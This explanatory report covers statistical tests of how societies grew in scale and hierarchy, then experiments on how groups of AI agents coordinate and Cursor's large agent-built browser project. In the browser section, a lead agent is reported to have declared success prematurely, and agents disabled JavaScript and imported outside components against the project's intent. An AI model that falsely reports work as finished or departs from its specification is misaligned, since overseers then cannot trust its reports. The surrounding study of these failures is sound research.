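Shin and colleagues also proposed an explanation for collapses with no obvious outside cause. A polity might grow without developing enough ability to process information. Its government would then perform badly, its parts would lose touch with each other, and the polity would lose out to better-informed rivals. They suggested that such mismatches might have contributed to the instability of the Mississippian chiefdoms of North America, which repeatedly gained and lost levels of authority. But they acknowledged that wars, poor maize harvests and disputes over succession could be enough to explain that instability.

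*The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that societies have lost scale and complexity, both in studies of related cultures and in global time series, though gains seem to be more common. To test the proposed mechanism, researchers would have to check whether polities with poor information processing for their size were more likely than others to decline in the following centuries. Shin and colleagues considered the Seshat database too small for this. The Inca empire, the most extreme mismatch in their sample, is of little use as evidence because the Spanish conquered it soon after it reached its full size.

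### Attempts to test the thresholds

Kohler, Bird and Wolpert then asked specialists whether the model fitted Greece, the Andes, Mesoamerica and the Trypillia megasites, and concluded that all four fitted "more or less well". But they had no statistical standard for a good fit, because nobody could place a new society on the two components without coding all 51 variables. A megasite with 15,000 residents, for instance, is smaller than a typical polity at the Scale Threshold but larger than a typical capital there.

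The specialists' own results were less favourable to the model. Gary Feinman and David Carballo rated the writing of 30 pre-modern cases on a ten-point index. They found only a weak correlation with the size of the polity or its largest settlement, mostly because of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. They argued that how much people wrote depended as much on the form of government as on scale. They also identified four periods of rapid growth in Mesoamerica, each of which followed or roughly coincided with new ways of communicating. This suggests that information may limit growth repeatedly, rather than chiefly at two particular thresholds.

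Kohler and colleagues described the original analysis as "somewhat crude" and the model as tentative. One problem is that polities enter the database at different dates and levels of complexity, which strongly affects the pattern to the left of the first threshold. They proposed a better test that measures how fast polities grow. If poor record-keeping holds back growth, polities should grow more slowly just before a major improvement in information processing and faster just after it. They knew of no one who had tried this test.

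The archaeologist Laura Ellyson (2022) tested Johnson's ideas more directly. She used the two thresholds to divide the Seshat polities into three groups, then used regression to find which characteristics predicted a polity's number of hierarchical levels within each group. Below the Scale Threshold, the predictors were territory, the size of the largest settlement and the development of government. Between the thresholds, they were population and the variety of texts. Above the Information Threshold, they were territory, the size of the capital, government and infrastructure.

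Scale therefore predicted hierarchy in all three groups, as Johnson would have expected, but only the first group clearly matched the predictions of Shin and colleagues. The role of government is partly a matter of definition, since a polity with professional officials and courts will usually have several levels of authority. Ellyson also couldn't test the threshold of six because, as *Information processing tied to emergence of hierarchy in human societies* (2022) explains, Seshat doesn't record how many officials worked at each level or how often people had disputes.

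### Warfare and agriculture as causes of growth

In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) compared 17 possible causes of three outcomes: social scale, the number of hierarchical levels and the specialisation of government. They used a larger version of Seshat, with 373 societies in 35 regions. For each outcome, they tested whether conditions in one century predicted the outcome in the next, after allowing for its earlier value. They tried more than 100,000 combinations of causes and chose the ones that fitted best, with a penalty for each added cause.

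The strongest predictor was the spread of iron and cavalry. The variety and sophistication of military technology, used as a measure of the intensity of warfare, had a further effect. Productive agriculture and a long history of farming also helped. Models that replaced warfare with trade, public works, information systems or similar factors fitted much worse.

Their equation for social scale, S, shows the size of the effect:

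S(next century) = −0.24 + 1.2S − 0.04S² + 0.10A + 0.00002L + 0.16M

A is the farm yield in tonnes per hectare, L is the number of years since farming became common, and M is 0, 1 or 2, depending on whether a region has neither iron nor cavalry, one of them, or both. A score of 6 corresponds to about a million people, and each point represents a tenfold difference. The arrival of both iron and cavalry adds 0.32 points, which roughly doubles the expected size after a century. The effect then builds up, so that with a yield of one tonne and 3,000 years of farming, the size at which growth levels off rises from about 36,000 people to about a million.

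Total population, the measure of scalar stress, was not in the best model for either hierarchy or government. Information systems were in two of the three best models, but their effects were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This is evidence against the idea that a larger population regularly leads to more hierarchy a century later, but weaker evidence against scalar stress itself, because Johnson thought population was a poor measure of how many parties have to agree. A growing polity might also reorganise within 20 years, in which case both changes would appear in the same century.

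What makes a polity grow may also differ from what holds it together afterwards. Turchin and colleagues thought infrastructure, markets and ideology probably helped maintain large societies, even though they did not appear to drive growth. In *The Origins of States*, David Schönholzer and Pieter François combined Seshat with archaeological and farming data and found more support for Carneiro's theory. States were much more likely to form where land was more productive than its surroundings, as in the Nile valley, so people who left would have been worse off.

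Cause might also run the other way, with complex states developing better weapons. *Rise of the war machines* found that world population, connections between regions, iron and horse riding had a major influence on a polity's military technology, while the polity's own population, territory and government did not. Stateless people on the steppes north of the Black Sea invented mounted warfare, so large states can't have been its original cause.

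Horses are still hard to interpret as evidence because they carry messengers, officials and goods as well as soldiers. Shin and colleagues used the shortage of such animals to explain why American polities stayed small. Turchin and colleagues themselves attribute the Aztecs' small territory mainly to the need to move troops and supplies on foot. The effect attributed to cavalry may therefore come partly from faster communication and easier transport.

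Hawaii is a case without this complication. At least four chiefdoms ruled the islands when James Cook arrived in 1778. Soon after Western weapons became available, Kamehameha I used them to unite the islands, before Hawaiian had a written form.

### Grain, taxation and writing

Researchers have also run several statistical tests of Scott's theory that early states depended on grain. Mayshar and his co-authors (2019) argued that hierarchy depends less on how much food farmers produce than on whether an elite can seize it. They pointed out that some regions with productive farming had not developed complex hierarchies, and that many of these regions relied on roots and tubers.

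In *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago*, Opie and Atkinson describe a study they published in 2025. They placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages and used it to estimate the order in which cultures gained or lost grain farming, taxation, writing and states. For example, if related cultures all grow grain but only some have states, their common ancestor probably grew grain before any of them formed a state. Opie and Atkinson concluded that grain tended to come before states, while intensive farming was as likely to follow a state as to precede it. They also linked the adoption of writing to taxation.

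Turchin and colleagues found no such effect. Grain appeared in only one of their best models, with a negative effect that was not statistically significant. But the two designs can easily give different answers. A region's main crop seldom changes, so it may do little to predict what happens in a particular century, even if it affects whether a state ever forms.

*Bayesian phylogenetic analyses cannot be used to test hypotheses about the evolution of large societies*, a critique of the 2025 study, argues that the method can't identify the causes of state formation. There is good reason for caution, because people can adopt writing or taxation from unrelated neighbours. Conquering states also often spread their own languages, so the language tree is partly a result of state formation. The tree is better evidence about which features tended to occur together than about why states formed.

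### Missing data, related cases and lost records

For many early polities, nobody knows whether there were full-time judges or how many people lived in the capital. Both Shin and colleagues and Turchin and colleagues used multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values based on the available data. This makes the uncertainty visible, but assumes that missing values follow similar patterns to known ones. If large polities usually have writing, imputation will tend to code a large polity as having writing when no evidence survives either way, which could hide the most informative exceptions.

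Treating missing evidence as absence can be worse. In 2019, members of the Seshat project published a paper in *Nature* on whether belief in moralising gods came before or after complex societies. Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that the paper's conclusion depended on treating unknown cases as societies without such gods, and the Seshat team retracted it in 2021. The 2022 study has a milder version of the problem, because Seshat counts a weapon as absent if there is no evidence that the polity used it. The armies of well-excavated and literate polities may therefore appear more advanced, relative to others, than they were.

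The cases also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The 414 observations used by Shin and colleagues come from only 30 regions, and a region in one century usually resembles itself in the previous century. Some of their averages in the sparse middle of the range include as few as 20 observations. Neighbouring societies also copy each other, and related societies inherit similar institutions. Turchin and colleagues included terms for distance and shared language in their models, and Hamilton and colleagues made similar adjustments. These adjustments help, but they can miss a script or cavalry tactic that spreads along a trade route between distant societies with unrelated languages.

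Many of these studies also use the same data, so their results are not independent. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical and statistical research on history, found eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, six of which used the Seshat database. A systematic error in Seshat could therefore affect most of this research.

Writing affects what historians can know about a polity. A literate government leaves records of its officials, laws and taxes, while an equally elaborate government without writing may leave only buildings and roads. Researchers will usually find more levels of authority in the first, even if both had the same number. The surviving evidence would then make writing and hierarchy seem more closely connected than they were. Better statistics can't correct this bias without evidence of hierarchy that doesn't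 depend on writing, such as differences in settlement size, which archaeologists can measure in both kinds of society.

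## Controlled experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers can repeat an experiment with AI agents at any group size they can afford, which is impossible with historical societies. In recent tests, groups of up to 1,000 agents had to agree on a choice, combine information spread among them, or complete a task together. Most groups consisted of copies of one model with compatible goals.

### Agreement on an arbitrary choice

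The tests with 1,000 agents come from De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026). Their 2025 preprint, *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, describes the method in detail. Each agent starts with one of two opinions, "k" or "z", and the group starts evenly divided. At each step, a program picks one agent at random and shows it a list of all the other agents, described as "friends", with their current opinions. The agent then states which opinion it wants to support. The prompt includes no reason to prefer either opinion and no instruction to agree, and agents remember nothing from earlier steps.

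In groups of 50, agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while agents running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. De Marzo and colleagues also simulated fission with 150 agents running Llama 3 70B. If a group still disagreed after each agent had chosen about ten times, it split by opinion and each part tried again. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree, and one group of 25 agreed quickly. This resembles the splitting of a growing village, except that the agents separated because the simulation required it, not because they chose to.

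### How the critical group size is derived

The critical group size is the number of agents above which a group becomes very unlikely to reach full agreement within a practical time. To estimate it, De Marzo and colleagues first measured how strongly agents follow a majority. They described the state of the group by m, the difference between the two camps divided by the size of the group. If 35 of 50 agents support the first opinion, m is (35 − 15)/50, or 0.4. The probability that the next agent picks the first opinion is then:

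P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and β is the "majority force". If β is zero, agents choose at random. With m at 0.4, an agent joins the majority 69 per cent of the time if β is 1 and 92 per cent if β is 3. Physicists use the same formula for the alignment of atoms in a simple magnet. It fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A majority can sustain itself only if β is above 1. In the example, 70 per cent of the group supports the first opinion. If agents then choose it only 69 per cent of the time, the majority slowly disappears, but if they choose it 92 per cent of the time, the majority grows.

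Even a lasting majority may fall short of full agreement. If β is 2, the majority levels off at about 98 per cent. In a group of 50, that leaves one dissenter, who will soon join the others by chance. In a group of 1,000, it leaves about 21, who would all have to switch before anyone else defected.

Full agreement therefore requires a stronger majority force in a larger group. De Marzo and colleagues calculated from the size of random fluctuations that β must exceed roughly ½ log N, where N is the number of agents and the logarithm is natural. A simpler calculation gives the same result. An agent that sees everyone else agree still picks the other opinion with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)). If β equals ½ log N, this probability is 1/(N + 1), so about one agent switches for every N choices. If β is much lower, many agents switch and the group almost never becomes unanimous.

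As groups grow, this threshold rises, while the measured β falls for most models. The two meet at the critical group size. The time needed to agree grows only logarithmically with group size below that point, but exponentially above it.

| Model | Version | Critical group size | Majority force needed at that size |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | About 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About 80 | 2.2 |
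| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | About 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Above 1,000 | Above 3.5 |

The larger figures are rough. De Marzo and colleagues timed GPT-4 Turbo only once with 1,000 agents and three times with 500. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet they could give only a lower bound, because its majority force was still well above the threshold in the largest group they tested.

Critical group size generally rose steeply with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. But newer models don't necessarily have larger critical sizes. GPT-4o came out a month after this version of GPT-4 Turbo, and its critical size was less than a tenth as large.

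### A test of conformity

The agents had no task and nothing to gain or lose, so the experiment measures conformity. A simple program that counts the opinions and picks the more common one would have an infinitely strong majority force and could bring a million agents into agreement, so a large critical group size is not evidence of social skill. Poor counting alone does not explain a small critical group size, since De Marzo and colleagues found no major differences between models on simple counting tasks.

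The test also removes most sources of scalar stress, because each agent sees every other agent's current opinion and only one agent changes its opinion at a time. In the simulations by Perret, Hart and Powers, hierarchy lost its advantage when each speaker could reach many listeners at once, and conditions in the AI test are even more favourable. For most models, the majority force still weakened as the list of opinions grew, so complete information was not enough to remove the limit.

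De Marzo and colleagues plotted humans on the same graph, with a critical size of about 200 based on Dunbar's number. But that number concerns personal relationships, not how many people can agree on a letter when they can see everyone else's choice. Nobody gave people the same test, and there is little reason to think a group of slightly more than 200 would fail it. The critical sizes can be used to compare models, but they don't show that AI agents coordinate better than people.

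AlphaGalileo's press release about the study, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, warns that well-coordinated agents may all agree on a bad decision. De Marzo says in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that conformity alone could cause this, even if each agent is well aligned by itself. Groups may do better if their members exchange reasons as well as votes. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which debates between two agents led to substantially more accurate answers.

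### Combining scattered information

Most joint work requires members to combine what they know. In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in AI agents with 30 computing tasks. They divided the data for each task equally among 2 to 100 agents, who had to communicate to find the answer. The agents could message individuals, broadcast to everyone or use shared files. The experiment comprised 1,620 runs across three models.

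In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a partial result from each of the others, as Radner's managers did when they compared proposals. In intermediate tasks, such as calculating running totals, agents mainly need results from their neighbors in a sequence. In the hardest tasks, any agent may need information from any other. An example is sorting a list whose items are scattered among all the agents, each of which has to submit the complete answer.

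The table gives the percentage of agents running DeepSeek-V3.1 that submitted the correct answer.

| Difficulty | 2 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents | 20 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easiest | 85.0 | 72.0 | 68.7 | 65.7 | 38.1 | 40.6 |
| Middle | 61.7 | 55.3 | 28.3 | 29.5 | 17.4 | 14.3 |
| Hardest | 36.2 | 17.2 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Groups of 50 agents using GPT-OSS-120B also solved none of the hardest tasks. Their answers earned 8 to 16 per cent in partial credit, so the agents had obtained part of the information they needed.

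Larger groups also had larger problems to solve. Each agent held the same amount of data, so 50 agents faced a problem 25 times as big as two agents did. To separate the effect of problem size from that of group size, Liu and colleagues gave all the data to a single agent running GPT-OSS-120B. On the hardest tasks, its success rate fell from 80 per cent on problems meant for two agents to 27 per cent on problems meant for 50, while the groups' rate fell from 41 per cent to zero. Problem size therefore explains much of the decline, but groups did worse than the single agent at every size. This comparison was possible only because the data fitted into one agent's input. Larger amounts of data may have to be divided among agents.

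In 37 per cent of the runs whose logs Liu and colleagues classified, agents submitted an answer before they had heard from enough of the others. One agent in a group of 100 had contacted only 28 agents and answered 208 instead of 114. In 30 per cent of the runs, agents failed to converge on one answer, and in 29 per cent they received all the data but miscalculated. Some runs had more than one of these problems. Faster messages wouldn't correct a miscalculation, and they would help an agent that answers too early only if it waited for them.

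Agents looking for the largest number sent nearly all their messages to one member, although no one had assigned a leader. This is the "wheel" arrangement from Leavitt's experiments with people. It worked well for that task, but on the hardest tasks the agent at the hub received more data than it could process, and groups with such a leader did worse. Shaw had reported a similar overload among people.

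Shared files were usually a poor substitute for messages. With DeepSeek-V3.1, agents succeeded 32 per cent of the time with files, 39 per cent with messages to individuals and 40 per cent with broadcasts. With the other two models, agents also did worse with files than with individual messages, but slightly better than with broadcasts. With DeepSeek-V3.1, files carried about as much information as broadcasts, so the agents probably had trouble using it. Unlike the scribes of Uruk, who had an established layout with subtotals that any trained person could check, these agents had to work out for themselves what to write down and which files to read.

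### Communication networks of up to 100 agents

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, arranged 4 to 100 agents in six kinds of network, including chains, hierarchies and a full network that linked every agent to every other. Agents could exchange messages only with their direct neighbours.

Only the full network consistently reached consensus, and it took three rounds at every size. With 100 agents, it used about 2.6 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), even though it linked all 4,950 pairs of agents. Three types of sparse network used between 5.7 million and 18.3 million tokens and still failed to reach consensus, because information had to pass through many agents over more rounds. An agent can read messages from all its neighbours in a single round, so for this task extra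 links added fewer tokens than extra rounds did. This supports the idea that groups with enough bandwidth can agree without intermediaries.

More links didn't help with every task. When each agent only had to choose a different colour from its neighbours, sparse networks usually succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. When 50 agents had to form pairs, success was 24 per cent in the full network and 80 per cent in a hierarchy. However, the hierarchy had 13 rounds to finish the task and the full network had three, so the comparison favours the hierarchy.

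Orogat and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and their main text doesn't name the model they used. Their clearest result is for consensus, where the full network succeeded at all five group sizes.

### Teams with the same budget as one agent

A team may beat a single agent simply because it uses more computing power. To control for this, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams and single agents that had the same prompts, tools and total budget. It tested 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. In "independent" teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In "centralised" teams, an orchestrator divided the work and checked the results. "Decentralised" teams debated as equals, and "hybrid" teams had both an orchestrator and discussion between members.

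The effects ranged from an improvement of 80.8 per cent to a decline of 70.0 per cent and averaged close to zero. The largest improvement came from centralised teams on financial analysis, where success rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. One agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings or assessed business operations. The largest decline came from independent teams on a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where success fell from 56.8 to 17.0 per cent.

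The planning task had little work to divide. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see. Only a third agent did any necessary work, and the team's messages used up part of the budget.

Kim and colleagues also reported that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra computation coordination failures caused, not of how many more wrong answers the teams gave. The teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of single agents. Across all tasks, independent teams succeeded 37.0 per cent of the time, centralised teams 46.3 per cent and single agents 46.6 per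 cent.

Checking by equals also achieved much of the reduction, without a central authority. Nobody checked anything in independent teams, while members of decentralised teams could challenge each other, and those teams had an amplification factor of 7.8.

The number of reasoning steps grew roughly as team size to the power of 1.7, so a team three times as large would need between six and seven times as many steps. Kim and colleagues concluded that with a fixed computation budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. They chose to fix the budget, so an organisation that could pay for more computation would not face this particular limit, although its costs would rise as the team grew.

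Kim and colleagues found that teams helped less when a single agent could already solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version of the study in July 2026 under the title *Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration*. The evidence that teams help capable agents less is suggestive but not strong. The 260 results come from only six sets of tasks, and the interaction between team size and single-agent success was no longer statistically significant once Kim and colleagues accounted for this. Single-agent success itself remained significant, but that could simply mean that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

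*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Sander, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one, three, five and seven agents on command-line tasks. With GPT-5 mini, success rates were 29.6, 34.1, 34.8 and 31.5 per cent. With the weaker GPT-5 nano, they stayed between 9 and 11 per cent at every team size. The decline at seven agents was largely due to time limits, because the agents took turns and each added member made the process longer. Timeouts rose from about three per run with one agent to 50 with seven. Teams whose agents worked in parallel might have peaked at a different size.

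### Token use and the figure of eight

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) reports an experiment in which teams of 1 to 32 agents built small web applications, such as a library catalogue and an online shop. The average number of tokens per agent was lowest in teams of about eight for most of the applications, and in teams of six for a ticket-booking system.

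This measures token use per agent. Suppose one agent completes a job with 12,000 tokens, while eight agents use 80,000. The team uses 10,000 tokens per agent, so it appears more efficient, although it uses almost seven times as many tokens for the same job. Agents with nothing to do would also lower the figure. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture quality or speed. Total token use kept rising as they added agents. They assessed the quality of finished applications in a separate test that didn't vary team size.

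The best size on this measure also depends on the job. Imagine that a project has a fixed cost a, for reading the instructions and planning, a cost b for each agent, and a coordination cost c that rises with the square of the number of agents, n. The cost per agent is:

a/n + b + cn

This is lowest when the group size n is √(a/c), where a is the fixed cost. If a is 64 times c, the best size is eight, but for a project with four times the fixed cost it would be 16. The applications were all fairly small, which may be why their results were so similar.

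Eight is close to the threshold of about six that Gregory Johnson saw in laboratory groups of people, but this may well be a coincidence. Johnson's threshold came from meetings, where people have to take turns to speak, and the agents had no such constraint. Other AI tests peaked at five agents (the command-line tasks) or seven (Kim and colleagues' centralised teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash), but those peaks were in success rates. With so many measures, it is easy to find one that peaks near a familiar human number.

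### Rewards and competition

A few experiments give agents individual rewards or make them compete, so they are relevant to aligned interests as well as coordination. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, the physicist Neil Johnson (2026) considers agents in devices that compete for limited resources, such as charging slots or priority in traffic. Making each of these agents more intelligent can leave the group worse off. De Marzo and colleagues found a link between capability and agreement, but their agents had nothing to compete for.

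Well-designed rewards can lead members of a group to benefit it while pursuing their own gain. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes an artificial market in which agents bid for the chance to act, then earn or lose virtual money according to how much they contribute. The agents developed specialised roles without a central controller assigning them. On several tasks, groups of weaker agents outperformed a more powerful system working alone. Like employees' pay, such rewards align individual and group interests only if someone can measure each member's contribution well enough to reward it.

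### Mixed groups of people and AI agents

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how groups develop a shared way of describing something. In each of 40 rounds, participants met a random partner and each described the same abstract shape in writing. They then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. The share of participants who were AI agents ranged from 0 to 75 per cent.

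| Share of AI agents | Agreement compared with people alone |
|---:|---|
| 12.5% | 8.0% higher |
| 33.3% | 23.1% lower |
| 50% | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | About 4% higher |

When groups included only a few agents, the agents adapted to the people and slightly strengthened agreement. With more agents, neither side fully adapted to the other, and agreement fell. When agents were in a large majority, agreement recovered, but around the agents' choice of words. People working with only a few agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while groups with 75 per cent agents used words such as "triangle" and "square".

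The agents had an advantage because they ran on the same model. Before they exchanged any messages, their descriptions were much more alike than people's, and they changed their wording less afterwards. Copies of a model can therefore be partly coordinated without communicating, and greater bandwidth can't explain this kind of integration. The results for groups with a small share of agents are uncertain because the 12.5 per cent condition included only three agents in total.

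### The age of the models

None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026. For each main test of group size or composition whose models are known, the table lists the newest model and its age in December 2026.

| Study | Newest model | Released | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.5 years |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | March 2025 | 21 months |
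| Wu and colleagues | Kimi K2 Turbo | August 2025 | 16 months |
| Sander and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 16 months |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-Next-80B | September 2025 | 15 months |
| Kim and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 15 months |

The gap is even wider for Liu and colleagues, who used only models with downloadable weights, which were already behind the best commercial models at release. Newer models would probably make fewer of the calculation errors that spoiled many of those runs, so the collapse may no longer occur at 50 agents.

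It is harder to predict whether newer models would gain more from teamwork. GPT-5 mini benefited from a team but GPT-5 nano did not, which suggests that agents need a certain level of ability before they can help each other. But a more capable model leaves a team less room for improvement. Sander and colleagues also ran their team of five with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model from February 2026, though they didn't try other team sizes with it. The team solved 71.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 34.8 per cent when it used GPT-5 mini. This result was average among systems that used GPT-5.3-Codex on the same benchmark, so most of the improvement probably came from the model, not the team.

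## Large projects carried out by teams of AI agents

The tasks in these controlled tests were small, and most had a known answer. Companies have also put hundreds of agents to work on single projects that would take people months. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), the engineer Wilson Lin described how the AI coding company Cursor organised such teams and which arrangements failed.

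### Equal agents and a shared file

Lin began with agents of equal rank. Each one read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock let only one agent change the file at a time, so that two couldn't claim the same task. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock. Some kept it too long or failed to release it, and others changed the file without it.

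The waiting term of Gunther's Universal Scalability Law gives a rough idea of how severe this was. If waiting caused the whole loss, and 20 agents did the work of 2.5, then:

20 / (1 + 19σ) = 2.5, so σ = 7/19, or about 0.37

With σ at 0.37, no number of agents could do more than about 2.7 times the work of one.

This is only an illustration, because a measurement at one group size can't separate waiting from cross-talk. If cross-talk caused the whole loss instead, κ would be about 0.018, and a team of seven would do about four times the work of one agent. The measurement is also imprecise. Lin's later report, *Towards self-driving codebases*, put the output of the 20 agents at that of one to three, so σ could be anywhere from 0.30 to 1. Lin didn't say how he measured output. Forgetting to release a lock is also a mistake that a better model might avoid in a group of any size.

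Lin then removed the locks. Agents could read the file freely, but a change failed if another agent had altered the file in the meantime. This reduced the waiting, but the agents now made small, safe changes. None took responsibility for the difficult tasks, and the work went on for long periods without progress.

Among people, this might happen because of a conflict of interests, with everyone leaving the unpleasant jobs to others. Cursor's agents had no separate rewards, so a failure of coordination is more likely. Lin blamed the lack of hierarchy, but the models' default behavior may also have contributed. He later found that telling agents to "generate many tasks" produced only a few, while requesting 20 to 100 led them to attempt much more. So the agents might have taken on harder work even without a hierarchy if someone had told them to.

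### Planners and workers

In the arrangement Lin described in January, planners studied the code and created tasks, and workers completed them without coordinating with each other. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. This arrangement let hundreds of agents work on one codebase for weeks.

Lin's later report describes several versions of this hierarchy. In one, the whole team had to wait for its slowest worker. In another, a single lead agent had to plan, assign tasks, review code, merge the results and decide when the project was finished. The lead agent paused at random, did the workers' tasks itself and declared success too early. Lin thought this happened because it had too many different jobs.

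In the final design, a root planner oversees the whole project and can delegate parts of it to sub-planners, which can delegate further. Planners write no code. Each worker has its own copy of the code and sends one written report, including any problems it noticed, to the planner that requested the task. Lin dropped the judge because agents had become reasonably good at finishing their assigned tasks.

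This is a standing chain of command, or what Johnson called a simultaneous hierarchy. It removes nearly all cross-talk because workers never communicate with each other. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview with the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Lin showed a team with nine planners and 111 tasks in progress, or about 12 per planner. That is twice the span of control of six that Johnson considered typical for people, but these planners only had to read a report when each task ended.

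Lin had added an integrator to check quality and resolve conflicts between workers' changes, but it made things worse because hundreds of workers again had to queue. He removed the integrator, since workers could already resolve conflicts themselves. According to Willison's interview, most changes didn't conflict because the planners had divided the work well.

Lin also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors. Under that rule, a single typing mistake could halt the project while many agents tried to fix it at once. Without it, other agents soon repaired the errors that appeared, and Lin reported that the error rate stayed low and steady. This counts against the assumption that losses in a hierarchy only accumulate. But software is a favourable case, because a compiler (the program that turns source code into a working application) detects many mistakes automatically, while a ruler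 has no such tool for detecting that a governor has misunderstood an order.

Lin told Willison that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, but each machine ran only about 300. To go beyond that, Cursor split the browser project into separate streams of work, each with its own instructions, machine and planners. The 2,000 agents were therefore closer to seven teams of 300 than to one team.

### The quality of the browser

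The main project was FastRender, a web browser that the agents were supposed to write from scratch. They wrote more than a million lines of code in close to a week. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, Fortune).

Outsiders were sceptical at first because the project was failing its own automated checks and came without build instructions. Cursor soon added instructions, and Willison (2026) used them to build a working browser, describing the result in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. In the browser, Google's home page and his own website were legible and looked mostly correct. But Google's buttons had the wrong style, with a huge plus sign near one of them, and a closing quotation mark appeared several times on his page. He was impressed but didn't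 expect such projects to compete with Chrome or Firefox any time soon.

The browser also lacked JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because one of the agents had switched it off while the component that runs it was unfinished. Another agent needed that component, so it brought in an existing one from outside the project. Agents also used an outside library for arranging the elements of a page. Lin blamed his instructions, which had not specified what the agents had to write themselves.

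Between runs, people rewrote the agents' instructions, redesigned their hierarchy and chose the models, so Fortune's headline that the agents had worked "with no human help" is true only of each run after it started. Lin acknowledged that the structure of the first simple version could never have grown into a full browser, and he blamed the initial specification. People therefore did much of the work of setting the group's goals.

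### Evidence without a control group

A company's account of its own system can show that something is possible. FastRender showed that 300 agents could change the same code for a week without reducing it to chaos, which one might have doubted before 2026. Its code is public, so anyone can inspect it, and this also helps outsiders check other figures. Lin reported a peak of about 1,000 changes an hour, but by 23 January the project had nearly 30,000 changes in total. Even if the agents made all of them in one week, the average was only about 180 an hour.

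Cursor's reports of failure also deserve some trust, since the company sells coding agents and had little reason to invent problems such as agents failing to release locks. However, companies can choose which projects to publicise, and readers can't tell how many similar attempts failed.

Cursor's account can't show that the hierarchy caused the improvement, because Lin also changed the instructions and the models, moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.1 and then GPT-5.2. He thought the instructions mattered more than the models or the software that ran the agents. He also didn't give the same job to a smaller team with the same budget, a comparison that Kim and colleagues made in their controlled tests. The agents used trillions of tokens, which is more than a million per line of the browser's code if most went to that project. Twenty well-organised agents might have produced as good a browser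 with far fewer tokens.

Lin noted that the final design resembled the way some software teams operate. He suggested that this was emergent behaviour, because nobody had trained the models to work this way, and that it might be the correct way to organise software projects. The resemblance is some evidence that planners and workers suit large programming projects, but it is little evidence of how agents would organise themselves, because Lin designed the roles himself after trying several alternatives.

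A fair test would give the same specification, model and token budget to teams of, say, 1, 20 and 300 agents, with and without planners. Browsers are well suited to this because researchers could score the results with existing standard test suites instead of relying on the company's judgement.

### A search of DNA databases by 950 agents

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) announced a result from many more agents than most of Cursor's teams had. The agents searched for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Anthropic compared what they found to CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for gene editing.

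Zhang's *AI Agents Independently Discover an Unknown Enzyme System* (2026, in Chinese), in the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a search in which about 950 agents worked for 21 hours and narrowed almost 200,000 reverse transcriptases to about 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20. One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA next to an unusual enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria. It compared the repeats with known families, searched the literature and submitted the system for human review. Human scientists then showed in the laboratory that the virus copies the repeats into a set of short RNAs, but nobody yet knows what the system does.

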